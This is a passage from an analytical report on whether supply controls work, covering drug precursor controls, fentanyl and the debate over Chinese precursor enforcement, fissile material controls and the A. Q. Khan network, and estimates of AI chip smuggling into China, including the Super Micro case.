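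The second half of that conclusion is firmer than the first. Arrest data for 2009 were missing, so the researchers estimated them from the surrounding years, and the first break in foreigners' arrests appears in that same year. The figures for organised crime didn't rise steadily either. They jumped to 28.1 arrests a month in 2008, when producers rushed to work ahead of the new rules, then fell to 3.8 in 2010 and recovered only to 9.2 in 2014. There were no usable data on price or purity.

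Still, in 2017 the Czech Republic accounted for 264 of the 300 illegal methamphetamine laboratories that authorities reported in the European Union. Producers did not need a new recipe because they could drive to a pharmacy in a country with looser rules.

### Why some controls lasted longer

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls in five countries, and judged 14 of the controls effective and 23 ineffective. The tally means little because it counts the 1995 collapse in methamphetamine purity twice, once for the company closures and once for a federal law from the same year. The reasons for failure are more useful. Governments controlled chemicals that producers weren't using, targeted small producers when large ones supplied the market, or left another source open.

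The most durable result in the review concerns cocaine. The US had controlled one chemical used to refine cocaine since 1989. In the early 2000s, US production and exports of a close substitute surged, and in 2006 the government controlled the substitute as well. The price of cocaine in the United States then doubled, its purity fell by 35%, and the share of Americans who reported using it in the past month fell by 29%. Price, purity and use had shown little or no recovery when the studies ended five to eight years later.

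Heroin also took longer to recover than methamphetamine did in 1995. After the 1989 law, its price rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, and the disruption lasted two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin makers have fewer chemicals to choose from and cannot easily move because they depend on crops. Methamphetamine makers can switch chemicals and relocate. According to the review, methamphetamine controls usually worked for at most two years, although it also reports that the effects of Mexico's 2007 closure lasted longer.

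The cocaine result is open to some doubt. An American export rule should have made cocaine scarce everywhere, because the whole world gets it from South America, but nobody has shown that it did. Giommoni and colleagues say that findings this remarkable need checking in other countries. Most of these studies also compare one country before and after a change in the law, so other events at the time can distort their results.

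If the result holds up, it shows that governments have to anticipate the substitute. The 2006 rule came after refiners had switched to their second choice, and it apparently left them without a good third one. For any input, including AI chips, how long a control delays a buyer depends on how good the next option is and how long the buyer needs to make it work.

### Fentanyl: did supply fall?

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, was involved in most American overdose deaths by the early 2020s. China placed controls on fentanyl-related drugs during the first Trump administration. Mexican groups responded by moving a step up the supply chain, and they kept the trade going by buying precursors from Chinese companies and making fentanyl themselves.

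Overdose deaths from all drugs then fell from about 110,000 in the twelve months ending June 2023 to about 72,000 in the twelve months ending August 2025, according to Midgette and Reuter (2026) in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*. Almost all of the decline was in deaths involving fentanyl.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) proposed that fentanyl had become scarce, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Three of the co-authors, Caulkins, Pollack and Reuter, had no obvious bias towards this conclusion, since their earlier work found little sign that tougher enforcement raises drug prices.

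They had four kinds of evidence, which Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, describes in detail:

- The purity of the fentanyl powder that the DEA tested fell from about 25% at its peak in 2023 to about 11% at the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute a drug instead of raising its price.
- Fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, though the police had no obvious reason to lose interest.
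- On the discussion site Reddit, complaints of a fentanyl "drought" jumped in July 2023. The researchers read the posts to check that they were about fentanyl.
- In Canada, opioid deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and dealers started to replace fentanyl with related drugs.

The purity figures are the weakest of these. In 2023 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on large seizures, which are usually purer than what dealers sell on the street. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) points out that one DEA programme reported an average purity of 19.7% for that year and another reported 33.5%, while the chart that Vangelov and colleagues used gives about 23%. If the laboratories tested more wholesale powder in 2023 than in late 2024, some of the apparent fall in purity came from the choice of samples.

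The Reddit posts don't have this problem, although Reddit users are hardly typical of fentanyl users, and moderators banned posts about shortages for part of the period. The DEA also reported in 2025 that many Mexican producers were struggling to get key precursors. So supply probably did tighten, but the evidence is stronger for 2024 than for mid-2023, when deaths started to fall.

### Did scarcer fentanyl cause the fall in deaths?

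A drug shortage can save lives on this scale. Opioid overdose deaths in Australia fell by 60% after its heroin supply dried up in the early 2000s. This doesn't prove that a shortage caused the decline in North America, where deaths could have fallen for other reasons while fentanyl happened to be getting weaker.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the link by comparing national purity figures, which they read off the DEA's chart, with monthly fentanyl death rates in the four US Census regions. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. The table shows the change in each region's monthly death rate between the start and end of each period.

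| Region | July 2022 to September 2023: measured purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8% | October 2023 to September 2024: measured purity fell from 24.7% to 11.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

In three of the four regions, deaths fell while the measured purity of fentanyl doubled. Only the West matched the theory's predictions in both periods.

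A simple correlation is misleading here, because any two things that rise and fall over the same years will appear linked. To show this, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with two "negative controls", measures that could not plausibly cause them. The correlation was 0.63 with consumer price inflation and −0.73 with consumer confidence, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity.

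The remedy was a transfer function model, which predicts each month's purity from the preceding months and keeps only the part the prediction missed. It filters the death rate in the same way, then tests whether unexpected changes in purity coincide with unexpected changes in deaths. The link was statistically significant only while purity was falling, and then only in the Northeast and the Midwest, not in the South or the West.

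In the Northeast, each percentage point of fentanyl purity was associated with 0.027 monthly deaths per 100,000 people. Purity fell by 13.5 points, which would account for about 0.36 of the 1.02 drop in the monthly death rate. The same calculation for the Midwest gives 0.28 of a 0.75 drop. Taken at face value, weaker fentanyl explains a little over a third of the decline in these two regions. The true share could be larger, because the model counts only effects within the same month, or smaller, because Dasgupta and colleagues suspect that even these associations reflect a shared trend.

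Their test also has weaknesses. Each regional model had only 12 or 15 months of data. For the Northeast in the first period, the margin of error is roughly −0.05 to 0.07, so the result is compatible with either no effect or an effect as large as the West's. If the DEA's sampling made purity look too high in 2023, the apparent paradox of rising purity and falling deaths may be partly a result of that sampling. Poor data can undermine the case for a supply shock without showing that there wasn't one. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this, saying that purity and deaths are linked and that local changes in purity may well matter, but that one national series cannot prove the cause of a national decline.

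They list other possible explanations, including more treatment, wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, recovery from the pandemic, fewer new users and more caution among existing ones. Midgette and Reuter examined several of these and found the main policy changes too small. Naloxone went on sale without a prescription in 2023, but an early study found it in only about 9% of pharmacies. After the government let more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, the monthly number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients hardly changed.

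They give more weight to a change in what dealers mix into the drug. Xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe wounds, was in about 20% of fentanyl powder in early 2022 and almost 40% two years later. In a study of people in two Midwestern cities with recent experience of overdose reversals, 46 of 52 said they had used less, changed how they took the drug or stopped. So a change in supply may have reduced deaths by making the product nastier, without a shortage of fentanyl.

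The two teams also disagree about whether stimulant deaths fell. Midgette and Reuter say that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl have barely changed, which points to a cause specific to fentanyl. Dasgupta and colleagues say that deaths from stimulants and other non-opioid drugs fell too, and a decline that broad points to a cause in society at large. The teams may be counting different deaths, because many people die with both fentanyl and a stimulant in their blood.

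### Did Chinese precursor controls cause the shortage?

The best argument that precursor controls reduced the fentanyl supply is that Canada was affected as well as the US. Mexican groups make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, while Canadian groups make their own, so a fight between Mexican cartels or a crackdown at the US border should not have affected Canada. Producers in Mexico and Canada both buy precursors from China, which is why Caulkins told the Washington Examiner that "the commonality is back in China" (*Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*).

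Canada was less uniform than this suggests. Dasgupta and colleagues note that opioid deaths in Toronto peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, while fentanyl purity stayed high until early 2024. A shortage may have helped later, but it can't have started the decline there.

The biggest difficulty is timing, because American deaths began to fall several months before China agreed to act against precursor sellers, around the time of a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) quotes Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the Science paper and thinks China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations were poor in the first half of 2023 and she would expect Beijing to have publicized any help it was giving.

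China's enforcement after the summit is easier to document. Its embassy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that between October 2023 and August 2025 the government shut down 286 companies, made more than 500 others delete sales information and removed about 160,000 advertisements. These are the government's own figures, and they measure enforcement activity more than its results. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei province said the company no longer sold much abroad, including to Mexico, but that selling controlled chemicals to foreign customers was still "not much trouble".

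Chinese controls could therefore have worsened a shortage in 2024 without starting the fall in deaths in 2023. Midgette and Reuter consider the Chinese explanation the less certain part of the supply-shock theory, and Reuter co-wrote both papers.

American methamphetamine producers nearly recovered from the 1995 closures within eighteen months, and Midgette and Reuter (2024) wrote that synthetic drugs are hard to control partly because so many substitute precursors exist. A Cato Institute essay points to suppliers in India and Myanmar, and to nitazenes, a separate group of synthetic opioids made from different chemicals. Yet American overdose deaths kept falling, from 81,313 in 2024 to 69,973 in 2025, by the provisional count in EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026). Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that it was "a puzzle" why traffickers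 had not found another source.

Chinese officials may have kept finding the substitutes and cutting them off, as the American government did with cocaine in 2006. Or fewer people may be buying fentanyl, which would give traffickers less reason to look for substitutes. Prices could help distinguish these explanations, because a shortage should make a pure gram more expensive, while a loss of customers should make it cheaper. The DEA used to give outside researchers detailed price and purity records, but it stopped in 2017.

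## Fissile material controls: do they stop groups and states alike?

A drug maker who loses one chemical can often switch to another, but a nuclear bomb maker has very few options. Every nuclear arsenal relies on fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are extremely hard to make. Governments have guarded them since the 1940s, so if supplier controls can stop anyone, they should work here.

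Fissile material controls appear to stop terrorist groups but only delay states. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, while Pakistan and North Korea both did so despite the controls. The claim about states is well supported. The claim about groups is probably right too, but the evidence for it is weaker than eighty years without a terrorist bomb might suggest.

### Why the material is the limiting input

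Mined uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant has to raise that share, typically to around 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. The general principles of a bomb have been public for decades, but they are no use without the material. Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that this is why nuclear rules treat enrichment and reprocessing as the sensitive steps.

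The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. Acton gives the thresholds as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium metal containing that much uranium-235 would take up about a litre and a half. The thresholds aren't physical minimums, and an experienced weapons maker may need less.

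Material security means the fences, guards and bookkeeping that keep thieves away from existing stocks. It can't stop a government from using its own stock, because the guards work for the government. Safeguards inspections are meant for that case. IAEA inspectors count the material a country has declared and check that none is missing. Export controls cover equipment, so that a country without an enrichment or reprocessing plant can't simply buy one.

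Inspectors depend heavily on what governments tell them. The IAEA visited an undisclosed site in Syria with nuclear material after the new Syrian government notified it, according to Reuters' *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, minister says* (2026). In August 2026 Syria's foreign minister said the material was not dangerous. The Assad family had ruled Syria for decades until 2024, and apparently it took a change of government to get inspectors to the site.

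Nobody lawfully sells highly enriched uranium to the public, so a terrorist group faces a simpler obstacle than a know-your-customer check. The group would have to steal the material, buy it from a thief, get it from a sympathetic government or make it.

### What thieves and smugglers have had to sell

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control. Nuclear Engineering International reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Of these, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use and 3,147 probably were not. The IAEA could not determine the intent behind the other 1,120.

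The total includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those happened during authorised transport, and in more than 59% of the transport cases the material is still missing. Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Thieves may want the devices for resale or scrap. These sources can injure people, but they can't produce a nuclear explosion.

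Trafficking incidents rarely involve weapons-usable material. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* counts 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious intent up to that year, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. States reported 236 incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of older cases. Only three of the 2024 incidents probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

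The best-known seizures date from the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when security at many of its nuclear sites was poor. In 1994 Czech police found about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity. The same year, German police seized about 360 grams of plutonium at Munich airport, less than a twentieth of the significant quantity for plutonium. Later seizures of highly enriched uranium, such as several in Georgia, were mostly of grams or tens of grams.

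If the lots for sale are the size of the one in Prague, a group that wants one bomb needs to buy about ten of them. With a 5% chance of detection per deal, the group would probably complete all ten, but with a 30% chance it would do so only about 3% of the time. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because undercover agents often pose as dealers in this market. In the Munich case, the buyers were German agents.

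The database can't show how much material changed hands undetected. Reporting is also voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 member states reported anything in 2025. Seizures also provide more evidence about sellers than about buyers, especially when the only buyer was an undercover police officer.

### Why has no group built a bomb?

At least two groups have wanted a nuclear bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, looked for nuclear weapons in Russia and uranium in Australia. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and seems to have been swindled. So a complete lack of interest can't explain why no group has built a bomb, although most armed groups have shown no sign of wanting one and can do terrible damage with ordinary explosives.

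Two failures are very little evidence of how hard the task is. Even if each serious attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, which would be alarmingly high, both would fail 64% of the time.

Lack of skill is a serious rival explanation. Aum had money, trained chemists and its own factory, yet its nerve agent was impure. A nuclear weapon would have been harder to make, though physicists have long disagreed about how much harder once a group has enough material.

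Both explanations can be true, because a group has to get the material and also turn it into a working weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that a determined group has a 1-in-20 chance of getting enough material and a 1-in-5 chance of building a bomb with it. Its overall chance is 1 in 100. If anyone could buy highly enriched uranium freely, that chance would rise to 1 in 5, and more groups would presumably try. On these numbers, the controls cut a group's chance of success by a factor of 20, even though most groups with the material would fail anyway. The controls would matter little only if hardly any group could use the material, and few governments would want to test that by relaxing them.

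It therefore seems reasonable to give the controls much of the credit for the absence of terrorist nuclear bombs, though nobody can say how much. The evidence still counts against the futility claim, because neither group respected the law and nothing in the record suggests that either came close to obtaining a significant quantity of fissile material.

### How export controls missed Pakistan

States can also build a plant to make fissile material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 lets members export specially designed nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the resulting material comes under safeguards. The treaty did not list the equipment, so fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to work out what it covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

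In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using Canadian and American technology. The United States then brought the main suppliers together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the group's early history from British archives. That history is a good example of a chokepoint that existed on paper before it existed in practice.

The first seven participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, so Cold War rivals were able to cooperate on nuclear export rules. Most of the others wanted to supply a country only if it accepted inspections at all its nuclear facilities, but France, the main obstacle to agreement, refused. The group published guidelines in 1978 and then did not meet again until 1991.

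It had also knowingly left a gap. The guidelines covered equipment with an obvious nuclear purpose but not dual-use goods, the ordinary industrial products that also work in a nuclear plant. By 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan was buying such uncontrolled goods. Britain had no forum for coordinating with other suppliers, so arranging controls on particular items took several years. Meanwhile the Carter administration concentrated on reprocessing and pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. France eventually did, but by then Pakistan was well on its way to making enriched uranium instead.

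This was substitution, as in the drug trade, but with only two routes to choose from. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Kelley, 2025) includes export controls and safeguards among the influences on which route a state takes. Not all other methods of enriching uranium are practical. Acton mentions that an American laser enrichment programme ended in 1999 after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion.

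### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took home plans for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter and heavier forms. From the mid-1970s he led Pakistan's enrichment programme. It relied on agents and trading companies abroad, who ordered parts from industrial suppliers and hid the final customer when necessary. At first they often didn't need to, because many of the goods were not subject to export controls.

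Khan later used the same contacts to sell. Iran became a customer in about 1987, and Libya and North Korea followed in the 1990s. For Libya's order, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts and front companies in Dubai forwarded them. No supplier had to know that it was equipping a weapons programme, and a government that examined only its own country's exports would have seen only part of the order.

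The network bought and sold for nearly thirty years, but it was not secret the whole time. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, according to Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. They had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which the authorities intercepted in 2003. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in early 2004.

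Montgomery argues that Khan slowed proliferation down, contrary to the usual story that his nuclear supermarket sped it up. Khan's plans were incomplete, inaccurate and for a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also came without tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers have but can't easily write down. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler machine and used Khan's instead. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, estimates that the resulting centrifuge took six years, compared with an average of two years for simple machines that countries designed themselves.

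Khan's customers inherited the same difficulties, and their orders were easier to recognise because they bought similar parts. Montgomery says that knowledge of the design also helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus. North Korea did better by choosing a newer Pakistani design and making the parts at home, probably by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make that test happen sooner.

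Montgomery overstates the net effect by calling it a non-proliferation success. Pakistan got the bomb, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, nearly all based on designs from Khan, and North Korea could enlarge its arsenal. The comparison of six years with two is also shaky, because the two-year average comes from countries that could design a centrifuge, and Pakistan might have taken longer than they did. Montgomery is more convincing on the narrower point that a smuggled shipment may be worth much less to the buyer than its contents suggest.

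### Koch and Kemp

Lisa Langdon Koch (2019) and Scott Kemp, a former US State Department adviser, seem to disagree about whether supply controls on states work. Koch's *Frustration and Delay* finds that the controls slow weapons programmes and also have secondary effects. If so, a list of the states that eventually built a bomb is a poor test of the controls, because it leaves out when they built it and what happened to the other states in the meantime.

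*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had defended export controls on similar grounds. It said they can't completely block proliferation, but they raise the cost and give other measures time to work. The delay matters because leaders keep deciding whether to speed up, slow down or stop a bomb programme, and a programme that has produced little for the money spent is easier to trade away. Libya, for example, had no working enrichment plant after years of buying parts, and it gave up the parts in return for better relations with the West.

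Kemp thinks that governments rely far too much on export controls. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what the machines require. He also used formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

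Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a slightly different finding from the same article, that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study in which a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission already thought that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

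But the countries best able to build a centrifuge were often not the ones trying hardest to build a bomb. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden. A separate presentation, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that none of the countries that caused most concern (Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea) could make centrifuges on its own. All of them turned to foreign procurement, much of it illicit. If that is right, export controls were quite relevant to the countries of most concern, even though they were irrelevant to most of Kemp's.

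Kemp could reply that these states imported parts because they could, and might have made their own if every supplier had refused. His comparison suggests that Pakistan would have finished its centrifuge sooner that way, though nobody can test this. But he agrees that a state must know how to manage a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technology controls made their problems worse. He also accepts that controls limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb.

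The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Koch finds that supply controls do affect a state that ignores them. Kemp argues mainly that the controls can't stop such a state, and few of their defenders claim they can. Neither paper settles how long the controls delay a state, though the delay probably ranges from almost nothing for an industrial country to decades for a badly run one.

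Kemp's remedy is to address the reasons states want the bomb, and the record gives him some support. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as twenty-five new states might get nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine countries have them today, as Knox and Squassoni (2021) note. The controls don't fully explain this, because at least a dozen states could make centrifuges without foreign suppliers and most of them have not built weapons. Alliances, trade and the stigma attached to the bomb must explain much of their restraint.

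### Uranium and chips

In some ways, chips look easier to control than uranium, which weakens Koonin's claim that nuclear-style control can't work for AI because there is so little to inspect.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity needed | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb | Thousands or tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model |
| Lawful uses | Few, mostly in government programmes and reactors | Many, in almost every industry |
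| Suppliers | A small number of plants, mostly under state control | Very few chipmakers, but many resellers and cloud companies |
| Detectability | Small amounts and small centrifuge plants are hard to find | Large data centres are conspicuous, single chips are not |
| Can the product be copied? | No, each bomb needs new material | Yes, anyone with the weights can copy a trained model |

The difference in quantity favours chip controls. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so ten thousand of the chips, installed in servers, weigh around 160 tonnes, which is much harder to smuggle than a litre and a half of metal. But partial control is more effective against bomb makers. A group with only half the uranium it needs can't build a bomb, so blocking part of its supply can stop it completely. A company with half the chips it wants can still train a smaller model or take twice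 as long, so partial control usually just leaves it further behind.

Lawful demand makes illicit buyers of AI chips harder to spot than illicit buyers of fissile material. An unknown company that asked for highly enriched uranium would alarm any seller, but one that asks for AI servers is an ordinary customer. A chip seller has to pick out the bad buyers from many good ones, as a bank does, and will make the same kinds of mistakes.

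Suppliers are harder to compare, because the comparison depends on what the evader is trying to get. Chipmaking is more concentrated than the manufacture of centrifuge parts was. Only one company sells EUV machines, whereas Kemp's simple centrifuge needs no controlled imports. But the nuclear suppliers had a wider agreement. The Soviet Union joined at the start, and the group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China, by contrast, is the main target of the American chip controls, and it makes its own chips and has strong reasons to make more.

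Uranium enrichment became harder to detect as the technology improved. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered forty-four acres, employed some 12,000 people and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), puts the cost of such a plant at as little as $20 million in 2014 prices.

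Today's largest AI data centres are huge, as the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were, but better algorithms could shrink them as the centrifuge shrank enrichment plants. That took about twenty years for enrichment, and it may happen faster for AI. However, chip smugglers have to keep smuggling because chips go out of date, whereas uranium-235 stolen in 1994 is as useful now as it was then.

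The last row of the table shows the biggest problem for chip controls. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, while someone who steals a bomb needs another 25 kilograms of uranium-235 to make a second. Khan's stolen plans were also easy to copy, but his customers spent years trying to turn them into working machines, whereas a stolen model already works.

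## AI chip export controls: how much gets through?

Smugglers of AI chips deal in servers, sometimes thousands of them, whereas known uranium smugglers have mostly dealt in grams. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered enough chip smuggling cases for researchers to estimate the total amount smuggled. A few of those cases also include prices, which give some idea of how much extra buyers pay to get around the controls.

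The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, or roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

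### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one from chips leaving the legal trade and one from chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which an indictment or a news investigation gave some idea of how many chips were involved. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is larger because a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the total.

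Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it by much more to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that officials and journalists have found about 25% of the smuggling. Nobody can measure this share directly, so Epoch AI relies partly on research into the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

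The estimated total depends heavily on what share of all smuggling the alleged cases represent. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really happened. If that was 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25% the total is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own diversion estimate has nearly the same spread, running from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000.

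A shipment counts as "detected" here if somebody eventually finds out about it, even if nobody stopped the chips. Epoch AI expects the detection rate to be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, though by then those servers may have been running in China for a year.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025. Sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents,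 with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up, which helps explain why 660,000 is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting. It also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are unrelated. Both estimates rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably a little wider.

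### How other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives the medians that Epoch AI compares, with 90% ranges in brackets.

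| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
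| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on compute than on the number of chips, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried newer models. For 2025, it assumes about half the chips were B200s or the similar B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the other two probably did as well.

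CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, with a combined stock equal to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have been advertising the same servers. Even so, the listings make it hard to believe that the trade amounted to only a few thousand chips.

### The Super Micro case

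Super Micro is a Californian company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they describe as a broker and "fixer" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

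Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the group conspired to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, a front company bought the servers and brokers sent most of them on to China. The front company had no use for the servers and nowhere to keep so many. But Epoch AI notes that the indictment places only $510 million worth in China, from shipments in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

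The alleged scheme also defeated an inspection in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to check servers that were supposed to be in storage. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China, and that Sun helped set out non-working replicas and lied to the officer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the replicas had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

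AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. His part in the conspiracy is no longer in dispute, but his plea doesn't prove that $2.5 billion of servers reached China or that the other two men were guilty. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

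### The Megaspeed case

Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They were not necessarily smuggled, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, in the Super Micro case. It adds a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to order servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The Justice Department says one of his companies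 develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

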